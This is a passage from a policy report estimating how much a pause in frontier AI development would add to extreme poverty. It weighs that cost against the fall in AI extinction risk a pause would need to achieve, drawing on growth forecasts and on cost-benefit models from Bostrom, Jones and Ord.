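Poor countries may also be unable to use all this cheap skilled work. Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) raise this possibility in a November working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* Björkegren (2026) argued in an earlier essay, *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, that fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in high-income ones. Firms in rich countries are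 adding AI to existing jobs. A country with few managers and technicians has fewer jobs to add it to, and its shops and clinics often keep no digital records for an AI to use.

Björkegren doubts that a million data scientists would do much for smallholder farms, which mainly face other problems. Still, he sees a possible advantage if AI can do a whole job instead of assisting a professional. A shopkeeper with little schooling could then ask for a complete marketing plan. Automated medical advice might add far more in Kenya, which has two doctors for every 10,000 people, than in the United States, which has 37. Kenya also has fewer rules restricting such advice, which could make it easier to offer but leaves patients less protected when it is wrong.

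In an IMF working paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) similarly think that poor countries' chances of catching up depend mainly on how well they can put new knowledge to work, and less on simply having AI. A technology can spread widely without closing the gap in productivity. ChatGPT has spread quickly in middle-income countries with no clear evidence yet of faster growth there, which fits that view.

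### The modest forecasts

Most mainstream economists expect AI to add much less growth than in Latham-Proença's scenario. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, a footnoted version of his essay, reports that they estimate 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, while AI insiders estimate total growth of 10–20% once machines do everything.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimate gains of 0.1 to 0.95 points a year for countries in the OECD and the G20 group of large economies. Unlike Latham-Proença's, their model includes trade and the spread of knowledge between countries. They conclude that strong gains in the industries most exposed to AI ultimately depend on a country adopting AI itself. Apart from India, Indonesia and South Africa, these countries have few extremely poor people.

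Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, mostly at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared 56 economies and 16 industries. They found that generative AI is likely to raise growth more in advanced economies than in emerging ones, widening the income gap in the near term. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, a bulletin from the same bank, attributes much of the difference to digital infrastructure, skills and institutions, and predicts that the gap will narrow if emerging economies improve them. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, points to another obstacle for the poorest countries, which have few knowledge-intensive service firms, the kind of business AI helps most.

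The IMF's high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa adds about 4% to GDP in total over ten years, according to Coefficient Giving. If everyone's income rose by that same percentage, someone living on $1.95 a day would gain about 8 cents a day, but they would need another $1.05 to reach the $3.00 poverty line.

Poor Africans gain more in the first decade under the cautious IMF forecast than under Latham-Proença's explosive-growth one, because he delays the whole AI boost by ten years, including gains from chatbots and weather forecasts that have already reached some people. Over 25 years, they gain far more under his scenario. Someone whose income rises with the African average would have about $5 a day by then, compared with roughly $1.80 if the recent decline continued.

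The World Bank has published intermediate scenarios. Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory* reports that AI could make the 2030s the strongest decade for world growth since the 1970s under optimistic assumptions, but would not fully reverse the recent slowdown under less optimistic ones.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

The disagreement is only partly about economics. The economist Anton Korinek co-wrote both the 2024 paper from which Latham-Proença took his 18% and the 2021 warning with Stiglitz. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate three futures to 2030, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. Korinek can produce both high and low estimates because each rests on a different assumption about how much work AI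 will take over.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes predictions ranging from the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of under 2% more US output over ten years to claims that the world economy could grow by over 30% a year. Explosive growth requires machines to do nearly everything, including building more machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theory and concludes that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth. If people still have to do even a modest share of necessary tasks, those tasks limit growth in the rest of the economy.

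The 18% growth rate also depends on how much people invest. In the paper it comes from, $2 of machinery produces $1 of output a year, a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, and society invests 56% of its output. That gives 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18%. If people invested 25% instead, the same economy would grow by only 2.5% a year, even with no human workers. People might invest far more if returns were that high, but no country has yet had the chance to show this.

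*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note to the essay, changes one assumption at a time. The table shows how much welfare poor countries lose over 25 years because of the lag in each case, with the central case set at 100.

| Changed assumption | Cost of the lag |
|---|---|
| Central case | 100 |
| Machines take over half of the remaining tasks | 37 |
| Growth at full automation is 10% | 52 |
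| Growth at full automation is 30% | 170 |
| Takeoff lasts 30 years | 40 |
| Takeoff lasts 5 years | 147 |
| Lag is 5 years | 60 |
| Lag is 20 years | 123 |

A very fast takeoff combined with a long lag would be the worst outcome for inequality, but Latham-Proença notes that the two are unlikely to occur together. If machine costs fall faster, rich countries automate sooner, but robots also become profitable sooner in poor countries. Halving both the takeoff and the lag in the central case, to seven and a half years and five years, reduces the eventual gap from fivefold to about 2.2-fold.

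The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas, whom Proenca quotes, consider double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and suggest a baseline of 4–5% a year for the leading economies, two or three percentage points above normal. At that rate, a ten-year lag would leave poor countries' incomes 18–26% lower than if they had adopted AI immediately. Delay would still matter on that forecast, but there would be little support for the claim that AI will soon end poverty.

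Latham-Proença lists trade, capital flows, migration and the ownership of AI among the things his model omits, and writes that its central number is "too fragile for a literal bet". The forecasts that compare countries still agree that rich ones will gain more, at least early on. None of the published numbers shows sub-Saharan Africa growing fast because of AI within the next ten years.

### From a country's income to a poor family's

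These models mostly predict average income, and Latham-Proença warns that treating the developing world as a single block hides how unevenly people within it may gain. When the poor shared in past growth, it was largely through their work. East Asian factories needed millions of workers, so much of the new income was paid as wages. Tadepalli points out that income from growth driven by machines would go to the machines' owners instead, and the government would have to tax and redistribute it before most people benefited.

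He is fairly confident that the United States would do this and much less confident about poor countries. Governments have paid for schools and clinics partly because they need healthy, educated workers. A ruler whose income came from automated mines and farms might need far fewer of them. Rulers of some oil-rich states already depend little on their citizens' work, and cobalt mining in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has done little for most Congolese.

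But if machines did raise a poor country's income fivefold, ending extreme poverty there would take only a small part of the new wealth. Fabre's estimates for India show how quickly the tax needed to end it falls as a country gets richer. A country that now can't close its poverty gap even by taxing its better-off citizens at 100% could then close it with an ordinary tax, if its government chose to.

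## What a slowdown would cost people in poverty

Forecasts of AI-driven growth cover whole countries over decades. Judging a slowdown requires knowing how many more people would live below the $3.00 poverty line, and for how long, if companies built their next models later. The rough estimate below is original to this report, and its inputs are judgments that readers can replace with their own.

The unit is a person-year, meaning one person living in extreme poverty for one year. Suppose AI would lift 100 people out of poverty, ten a year for ten years. If all of this happens a year later, each of the 100 spends an extra year in poverty, so the delay costs 100 person-years. If 30 of them would have escaped anyway, through ordinary growth or cash, it costs 70. The loss is therefore a product of five numbers:

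extra person-years = people who would otherwise still be poor × chance that AI speeds up growth sharply × share of those people it would lift over the line × share of the gain that needs models nobody has built yet × years of delay

### Choosing the numbers

In the middle case, the number of extremely poor people would stay at today's 811 million without new AI models. The World Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor now if poverty had kept falling at its 2000–13 pace, so the low case of 500 million requires that progress to resume. The high case is 1.4 billion, roughly Mahler's projection for 2050.

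The chance of sharply faster growth is the hardest number to choose. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists put the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 14% on average, meaning that AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks. In that scenario, the median economist still expected the US economy to grow by only 3.5% a year. But the survey closed in February 2026, AI has advanced quickly since, and growth could take off after 2030. Latham-Proença, whose model of delayed automation in poor countries appeared with Coefficient Giving, also says that believers in powerful AI have predicted the past five years better than sceptics have. The three cases put the chance of sharply faster growth at 15%, 40% and 90%.

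Fast growth might still miss many of the poorest people. The World Bank's *Economic growth and poverty reduction* compares pairs of household surveys from 89 countries. On average, when GDP per person rose by 1%, household consumption also rose by about 1%. In sub-Saharan Africa it rose by only half as much, and even less where there was war or heavy dependence on certain natural resources.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected emerging and developing economies to grow by close to 6% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Populations in the poorest countries grow by nearly 2.5% a year, so growth per person would be about 3.5%. If half of that reached households, someone living on $1.95 a day would need about 25 years to reach $3.00. The median expert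 gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 11% or higher, and even at 11% it would take about ten years.

Other evidence suggests that many people would be left out. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050, and 33 of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption. The World Bank notes that the only productive asset of nearly all poor households is their ability to work, and AI may reduce demand for it. Even M-Pesa, a famous success, lifted only about 2% of Kenya's households out of poverty, according to the newsletter Under Development. The three cases assume that sharp growth would lift 25%, 50% or 90% of the people concerned out of poverty.

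Some of the gain would come from models that already exist. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that heavy ChatGPT users got seven times as much reasoning from the model as typical users on the same paid plan, and argues that most countries use far less than today's AI makes possible. OpenAI sells the product, and people who pay $20 a month for it are not extremely poor, but existing AI can probably do much more than people now use it for.

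Latham-Proença's equations give a rough way to turn this into a share. In them, each further increase in automation adds more to growth than the one before. If existing models could eventually take over a quarter of the tasks people now do, they would provide about 15% of the full boost to growth, and if they could take over half, about 36%. New models would provide the remaining 64% to 85%. The middle case uses 75% and the high case 100%. The low case uses 40%, because forecasts, phone tutors and cheap software may matter more to the very poor than robots do.

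### Does a one-year pause cost the poor a year?

In Latham-Proença's model it does. If machine costs stop falling for a year, firms in poor countries start buying machines a year later.

A pause on frontier models would only slow that fall in costs, since manufacturers could keep improving robots and engineers could keep refining existing models. If costs fell half as fast as usual, a one-year pause would delay the purchase by six months.

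Poor countries also have to wait for things that have little to do with AI models. Suppose a country needs 12 years to build its power lines and train its engineers, and the machines would become affordable in ten. A one-year pause would not delay the country, because the machines would still be affordable before it could use them. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and robot factories take years to build.

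Better policy could also make up the lost time. If cheaper loans, lower tariffs on machinery and steadier electricity cut poor countries' cost disadvantage from tenfold, as in Latham-Proença's central case, to eightfold, the lag would shrink by 3 × log₂(10 ÷ 8), or about one year. Governments could make these changes without a pause, so only the changes that a pause prompts count in its favour.

Critics of a pause often warn that chips and research ideas would pile up and that progress would speed up sharply once it ended. That might be dangerous, but it would also shorten the delay for the poor, so critics who make this argument can't also claim that the poor would lose the full length of the pause. For a one-year pause, the low, middle and high cases use assumed delays of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 year. If the pause brought on an AI winter that doubled the delay, the loss would double too.

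### Three cases

| | Low | Middle | High | Middle-case result if only this number changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People otherwise still poor | 500 million | 811 million | 1.4 billion | 60–168 million |
| Chance of sharply faster growth | 15% | 40% | 90% | 36–219 million |
| Share lifted over the line | 25% | 50% | 90% | 49–175 million |
| Share of gain needing new models | 40% | 75% | 100% | 52–130 million |
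| Effective delay, in years | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 61–122 million |
| **Extra person-years of extreme poverty** | **4 million** | **97 million** | **1.1 billion** | |

In the middle case, a one-year pause adds 97 million person-years of poverty, an average of about 44 extra days for each of the 811 million people. Most of them would spend no extra time in poverty, while some would spend most of an extra year in it.

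The low and high cases differ nearly 300-fold because each sets every doubtful assumption to push the estimate in the same direction, so the true loss is probably much closer to the middle. The estimate depends most on the chance that AI sharply speeds up growth. Raising that chance from 15% to 90%, with everything else fixed, increases the loss sixfold, while the assumption about delay changes it only twofold. People who disagree about how much the poor would lose from a pause therefore mostly disagree about how powerful AI will be.

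The number could also be lower than four million. If AI took away poor countries' export jobs and that harm outweighed the gains, a slowdown would leave fewer people poor, at least while it lasted.

The length of the slowdown affects the loss more than any number in the table. If the loss is proportional to the delay, a 14-day waiting period that sets AI back by four weeks would add about 7 million person-years of poverty in the middle case, and a 60–90-day waiting period that sets it back by five months would add about 40 million. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, recommends a plan in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and a ten-year delay would add nearly a billion. That last figure is the least reliable, because over ten years poor countries could put existing models to use, which would reduce the loss, but their populations would also grow, which would increase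 it.

### The case for a far larger loss

Someone who thinks 97 million is much too low can cite Latham-Proença's estimate that adopting AI a year sooner is worth $42.6 trillion to low- and middle-income countries outside China. A one-year pause would delay the takeoff everywhere by a year, so poor countries would follow the same path a year later, just as they would if their adoption lag grew from ten years to 11.

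The $42.6 trillion is what poor countries gain when the lag shrinks from ten years to nine. Using the equations in the technical note to lengthen the lag from ten years to eleven instead gives a loss of about $33 trillion in today's money. The loss looks smaller because the model covers only 25 years, which end before the delayed countries have had their last year of catching up. Adding one more year raises the loss to about $42.5 trillion. So the argument holds up if the extra year is counted, which seems fair.

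The $33 trillion loss is about $6,100 for each of the 5.4 billion people in these countries, or almost a year and a half of average income. The loss also lasts, because if growth stays as high as the model assumes, a country that starts a year late has an income about 15% lower in every later year than it would have had. A sceptic who gives the scenario only a 10% chance should still count an expected loss of more than $3 trillion.

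In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument about people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, so waiting is also dangerous. In his models, giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for moving sooner. If that is right, people who argue for a slowdown need to give serious consideration to how it would affect the poor.

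But people in extreme poverty would bear very little of the $33 trillion loss. They consume about $230 billion a year at market exchange rates, around 1% of what the 5.4 billion people produce. If everyone's income rose by the same percentage, their share of the loss would also be about 1%, or $330–430 billion. Most of the rest would fall on people in places like São Paulo and Jakarta who already live on well over $3.00 a day.

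Dollars understate what the poorest would lose, since an extra dollar is worth much more to them. Coefficient Giving's method therefore values a 1% rise in income equally for rich and poor. By that method, the extremely poor, who are 15% of the population, would bear 15% of the loss. The income lost over the 25 years is worth as much as saving about 100 million lives, and their share is worth about 15 million.

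All of this assumes the model's central scenario, with full automation in 15 years, 18% growth and poor countries that eventually automate as fully as rich ones. It also assumes that the pause would delay automation in poor countries by its full length. Latham-Proença uses the $42.6 trillion figure to argue for speeding up adoption in poor countries, which would help whether or not anyone slows frontier AI.

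In the model, a pause also causes poor countries no loss for the first ten years, and more than three-quarters of the loss falls in the last five of the 25. Most of the damage from a pause in 2027 would therefore come in the late 2040s, which leaves a long time to shorten the lag.

### If the world would pay

The loss also depends on what rich countries would do for the poor in the meantime. If they funded the cash programme from *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, at $304 billion a year for the old $2.15 line or about $500 billion for today's line, poor people would not have to wait for AI to escape extreme poverty. A year's delay would then cost donors one more year of payments, so the loss from extreme poverty would be at most about half a per cent of a year's world output.

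Making up the expected loss would cost much less. At the programme's average cost, paying for the middle case's 97 million person-years would take roughly $70 billion, about two-fifths of the aid that OECD donors gave in 2025. Governments that agreed on a one-year slowdown could in principle agree to pay for this too.

The cap is incomplete, though, because the programme would still miss about 80 million people and would not replace the larger gains above the poverty line that AI might bring. Governments would also need time to build registers and payment systems, so a programme started on the day a pause began might not reach many families before the pause ended. In practice, the cap applies only if donors start the programme well before a pause.

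### If the world would not pay

The record of aid makes this the more likely case. If so, poor people would lose whatever they would have gained from new models that year.

But then people who argue against a slowdown on behalf of the poor can't easily rely on AI companies and rich governments to share their wealth, because the same governments would have to be generous with the proceeds of AI while being unwilling to spend half a per cent of output now. Their argument would have to rest instead on growth in poor countries and cheaper goods.

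Even if donors gave only their 2025 share of income, aid would reach $500 billion once rich countries were about 2.9 times as rich as they are today. In Latham-Proença's central case, that would happen 13 or 14 years after the takeoff began, when AI would barely have started to raise poor countries' own growth. At the 3.5% growth that economists expect even with rapid AI progress, it would take about 31 years.

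Those dates assume that donors give all of their aid as cash, which they have never come close to doing. If they gave only the $28 billion that now goes to the least developed countries as cash, and that sum grew with donors' income, it would reach $500 billion about 24 years into the takeoff. By then, on the same model, growth would already have lifted someone on $1.95 a day over the line if their income followed the African average. So gifts could matter only if growth were explosive and donors shifted their aid to cash.

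Cheaper goods alone can't support the claim either. For someone living on $1.95 a day to reach the equivalent of $3.00, the price of everything they buy would have to fall by 35%. If the goods that AI makes cheaper take up a tenth of their budget, even making those goods free would raise their living standard only to about $2.17. AI would have to make food much cheaper, which would require better seeds, cheaper fertiliser and machines on small farms.

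That leaves growth in the poor countries themselves, which is possible but slow to reach poor households. AI leaders have said least about this part of the claim.

### Gains that the poverty count misses

Defenders of rapid progress can object that the $3.00 line is the wrong measure. A shopkeeper in Lagos living on $5 a day would welcome a higher income, but that gain wouldn't change the number of person-years spent in extreme poverty. The World Bank counts 3.7 billion people living on less than $8.30 a day, and a single shock could push most of them back into deeper poverty. If the other numbers in the middle case stayed the same, a one-year pause would add about 440 million person-years below $8.30 a day.

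This is a good objection, and the 440 million figure is a better guide than the 97 million for anyone who cares about poverty more broadly. But the larger figure probably overstates the loss, because more of these people would escape poverty without new AI models. Our World in Data expects the number of people living on less than $5 or $10 a day to keep falling on present trends.

Money may not be the best measure of what people gain. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced. The experts did not expect abundance to transform how people feel about their lives, though a world average can hide large gains among the poor.

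Health is different, because a death can't be made up for later. In 2023 about 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, most of them in poor countries. The median expert on the same panel expected 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, a difference of 1.15 million. If a pause delayed that entire improvement by a year, about that many more people would die by 2050. The expected number of additional deaths is about 280,000 with the middle case's numbers for the chance of a takeoff, the need for new models and the delay.

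That is a serious loss, and the person-year estimate doesn't include it. But many of the forecasters doubted that AI-discovered drugs would do much to reduce these deaths in the near term, and blamed the deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Doctors can already cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria. A pause also wouldn't make it harder for donors to reverse their cuts to malaria control.

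## Setting that cost against the risk of catastrophe

On all but the gloomiest forecasts, a slowdown would cost poor people something. Those who want one believe it would also lower the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction. The slowdown is worth its cost if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > benefit delayed

The arithmetic is the same as for insurance. If a house is worth $200,000 and a new boiler cuts the chance of losing it to a fire by one percentage point, the boiler is worth buying at any price below $2,000.

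The largest published estimate of the benefit comes from Latham-Proença's model of delayed automation, which values one year at about 115 million lives. That is 1.4% of the 8.3 billion people an extinction would kill. So even on this estimate, a one-year pause is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1.4 percentage points, say from 10% to 8.6%, counting only people now alive.

### What raises and lowers the bar

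If Latham-Proença's scenario has only a 10% chance of coming true, the expected loss is 11.5 million lives, and the bar for justifying a pause falls to a 0.14-point cut in risk. But a sceptic can't count on the full drop in the bar. The economist Charles Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the futures in which AI makes people far richer are also the ones in which it seems most likely to destroy them. If the other 90% of futures hold no danger, a pause that lowers the overall risk by 0.14 points must lower it by 1.4 points in the dangerous futures, which is the original bar. Doubts about whether the gains would reach poor families do lower the bar, because they shrink the benefit without changing the danger.

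The 1.4-point threshold is also based on a certain benefit, but people would enjoy the benefit only if no catastrophe came first. If the risk is 50%, the expected loss from waiting is half as large, and the threshold falls to about 0.7 points.

Counting future people lowers the break-even threshold much further. About 130 million babies are born each year. If extinction also prevents the births of the next thousand years, it eliminates roughly 138 billion lives, and a pause breaks even at 0.08 points. The threshold keeps falling as we count more future generations. Bostrom calculated in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, that for someone who counts all possible future people equally, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Few people would accept such a delay on behalf of a hungry family. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's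 Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base catastrophe policy on such reasoning, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Thresholds that count only living people are therefore more useful for policy.

Other benefits raise the bar. The 115 million lives cover only poor and middle-income countries outside China. If everyone else lost the same share of their income, the total would be about 177 million lives and the bar 2.1 points. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so if advanced AI ended nearly all disease and ageing, a year's delay could lead to up to 62 million more deaths, which would raise the bar to 2.9 points. A more modest medical benefit would add much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies 1.15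 million extra deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria if a pause delayed the whole improvement by a year, which would add 0.014 points.

If extreme poverty is the only harm counted, a pause needs to reduce the risk of extinction by far less to break even. In the middle case, a one-year pause adds 97 million person-years below the $3.00 line. I assume that a year in extreme poverty is as bad as losing a year of life, which is very generous to opponents of a pause. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, they would lose 332 billion years of life in an extinction. The pause then breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, or about one chance in 3,400.

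| What is counted | Loss from a one-year pause | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme poverty, middle case | 97 million person-years | 0.03 points |
| Extreme poverty, high case | 1.1 billion person-years | 0.33 points |
| Latham-Proença's scenario, 10% likely | 11.5 million lives | 0.14 points |
| Latham-Proença's scenario, certain | 115 million lives | 1.4 points |
| The same, with equal losses in rich countries and China | 177 million lives | 2.1 points |
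| The same, with an end to nearly all deaths | 239 million lives | 2.9 points |
| Latham-Proença's scenario, counting 1,000 years of births | 115 million lives | 0.08 points |

The middle case already includes a 40% chance that AI speeds up growth sharply. If only those futures are dangerous, the pause has to cut the risk within them by 0.07 percentage points to justify its cost, which is still a small reduction.

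A shorter delay needs a smaller reduction in risk to justify it. A 60–90-day waiting period that sets AI back by five months would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points on Latham-Proença's figures, and by 0.01 percentage points on the middle estimate of extreme poverty.

### How much of the risk a year must remove

Whether 1.4 points is a lot depends on how large the risk is to begin with. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, according to a later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

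On Latham-Proença's numbers, a one-year pause is justified if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points. If Irving is right about the risk, the pause must remove about a thirty-sixth of it. If the risk is 10%, the pause must remove about a seventh, and if it is 5%, more than a quarter. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% can reject the pause on those numbers, because even making AI perfectly safe would lower the risk by only one point.

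The poverty estimate is much harder to use this way. Even if the risk is 5% and a year of extra safety work removes only a hundredth of it, the risk falls by 0.05 percentage points, more than the 0.03 needed to justify a year's delay in ending extreme poverty. So an opponent of a pause who accepts the middle estimate, and agrees that a pause would reduce the risk slightly, needs another reason to oppose it, such as faster growth for people above the poverty line or longer lives.

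### Whether the loss is permanent

In June 2026 the policy researcher Séb Krier argued that because poverty persists, delaying AI needs a strong justification. Max Nadeau answered that the gain from getting AI sooner is not permanent and cited the philosopher Toby Ord's work on the value of progress.

Economists usually assume that if a burst of progress puts the world a year ahead, people in every later year are better off than they would have been. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord accepts this only if the date on which humanity ends doesn't move. Suppose a civilisation lasts ten years, the first worth 1, the second worth 2 and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. Moving progress forward by a year skips the year worth 1. If the civilisation ends on a fixed date because the sun burns out, it still gets ten years, the last worth 11, and the total rises to 65. But if it ends because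 it invents something that destroys it, that invention also arrives a year sooner, so the civilisation gets only nine years and the total falls to 54.

Ord suggests that the case for progress might survive if the future is good enough. If humanity's final years are ten times as good as the present ones, faster progress is worthwhile when there is more than a 10% chance that an outside event sets the end date. Skipping this year always loses 1 unit of value, while the extra final year adds 10 but arrives only if the end date is fixed, so the loss and the expected gain are equal at a 10% chance.

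A one-year pause gives the world an extra year like this one and delays everything after it by a year. In Latham-Proença's scenario, a country that starts a year late is about 15% poorer on every later date, but it still reaches each level of income, one year later. Extinction is a different kind of loss because it would prevent civilisation from ever reaching those levels.

Nadeau's reply is good when applied to civilisations but weaker when applied to people. A 60-year-old farmer in Malawi doesn't live a year longer because the world has paused, so if better seeds or drugs arrive a year late, she has one year fewer to benefit from them. The figure of 97 million person-years measures this loss. Ord's argument doesn't reduce it, but does answer those who would multiply it by every year that follows.

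Ord would prefer to speed up some kinds of progress relative to others, which he calls differential progress. A government could slow the development of frontier models while spending more on vaccines, crop research and putting released AI tools into clinics. Ord leaves open whether technology is among the things to slow. He also says that his argument doesn't weaken the case for progress over stasis, so it doesn't support a permanent ban.

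### Waiting for a safer operation

Bostrom now approaches the question from the opposite side. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations out. The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching is the better gamble if

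(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%.

The number depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The number also applies to a choice between building superintelligence and never building it, and few supporters of a one-year pause are proposing never to build it. A patient who would accept a 97% chance of dying in surgery because the alternative was certain death would still wait a month for a better surgeon.

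In Bostrom's timing model, about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting, so everybody gives up a 2.5% chance of reaching the better world. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by more than that, which works out to roughly two percentage points a year. This is close to the figure from Latham-Proença's scenario, though it comes from longer lives rather than higher income. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks, depending on how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year.

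| Risk if launched now | 10% of it removed a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 5% | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

So if the risk is around 20% and safety research goes well, a paper that seems to justify enormous risks also supports pauses of about the length Amodei hopes for. The delays generally lengthen if people care less about the distant future, because the extra centuries count for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month delay in the table becomes 2.6 years.

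Bostrom expects the fastest safety gains to come just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study the system itself. In one scenario, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year and much less after that. The best pause is then about four months if the starting risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a pause in 2027, before the dangerous system is built, would reduce risk less per year than a pause once it exists. He also finds that developers should let test results decide when to launch instead of setting a date in advance, which helps only if they are willing to let a bad result stop them.

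Poor people appear in the model mainly as people with less to lose. They tend to have fewer years left than people in rich countries even though they are younger, and someone with a hard life may reasonably take a bigger gamble on a good one. But the model gives everyone alive the same 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others and treats this as outside the paper's scope. An argument about poverty can hardly leave it out, because a woman in Burundi who can't get antibiotics today has little reason to assume that she will be among the first to get rejuvenation.

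### How much risk a higher income is worth

Bostrom's results depend mainly on longer lives, whereas Jones asks how much risk people should accept for more money. In his first model, each year of using an advanced AI permanently raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Based on what people pay to avoid danger, he estimates that a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption to an average American. The expected loss from one more year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so in this model the extra year is worth the risk.

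As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, so at some point they should stop risking extinction for more growth. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor (*log utility*), they should continue for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times as rich and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, as many economists think, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, they shouldn't start, because the expected loss is 12% and the gain is still 10%.

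In a second model, society takes a single gamble on AI, which raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the outset. The highest acceptable risk is 35% with near-log utility, and 4.9% or 1.9% under the two assumptions in which extra income loses value faster. Infinite wealth wouldn't raise the last two cut-offs much, because money can only do so much for a person. If AI also halved death rates, those cut-offs would rise to between 25% and 30%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units, so saving lives can justify a risk to lives in a way that higher income mostly can't.

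Coefficient Giving's method, which produced the figure of 115 million lives, also uses log utility. The 1.4-point bar therefore depends on the assumption under which Jones accepts the most risk.

That assumption is harder to reject for the poor. Jones writes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble, since extra money does much more for them. By his formula, with log utility, a year of life is worth about two years' consumption to someone living on $1.95 a day, compared with six for the American. For a permanent 10% rise in consumption, that person would accept up to a 5% risk of death, and the American only 1.7%. The steeper assumptions can't settle the matter, because Jones fits them to American lives. At low incomes, even the less steep of them implies that life on less than about $16 a day is worse than death, which most of the world's people would dispute.

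But a pause only postpones the gain. If AI would raise that person's consumption by 10%, they lose a tenth of a year's consumption for each year of delay. On the same formula, that is worth about 18 days of life, or 0.13% of 40 remaining years. So a person in extreme poverty who considered only the risk to their own life should welcome a one-year pause that lowered the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.13 percentage points. Under the IMF's scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, where AI adds 4% to incomes in ten years, a reduction of about 0.05 points would be enough. A larger boost to incomes would raise these thresholds, by a lot in Latham-Proença's scenario, though mostly more than a decade from now.

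*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* extends Jones's model to include both economic growth without AI and the option of pausing. Both additions weaken the case for accepting high risks, because the alternative is then better than stagnation.

In his later paper, Jones asks what the world should pay to make AI safer, assuming that someone builds it anyway. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to respond to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones assumes that researchers can remove only part of the risk from AI. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year is still justified in most of his scenarios, even without counting future generations, and the average justified level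 across his simulations is over 8%. The exceptions are scenarios in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

For comparison, the cash programme for the $3.00 poverty line would cost about 0.5% of world GDP. A government that acted on its own value of life could pay its share of that and also spend twice that amount on safety. It would then have less reason to choose between the two.

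### Whether a pause would lower the risk

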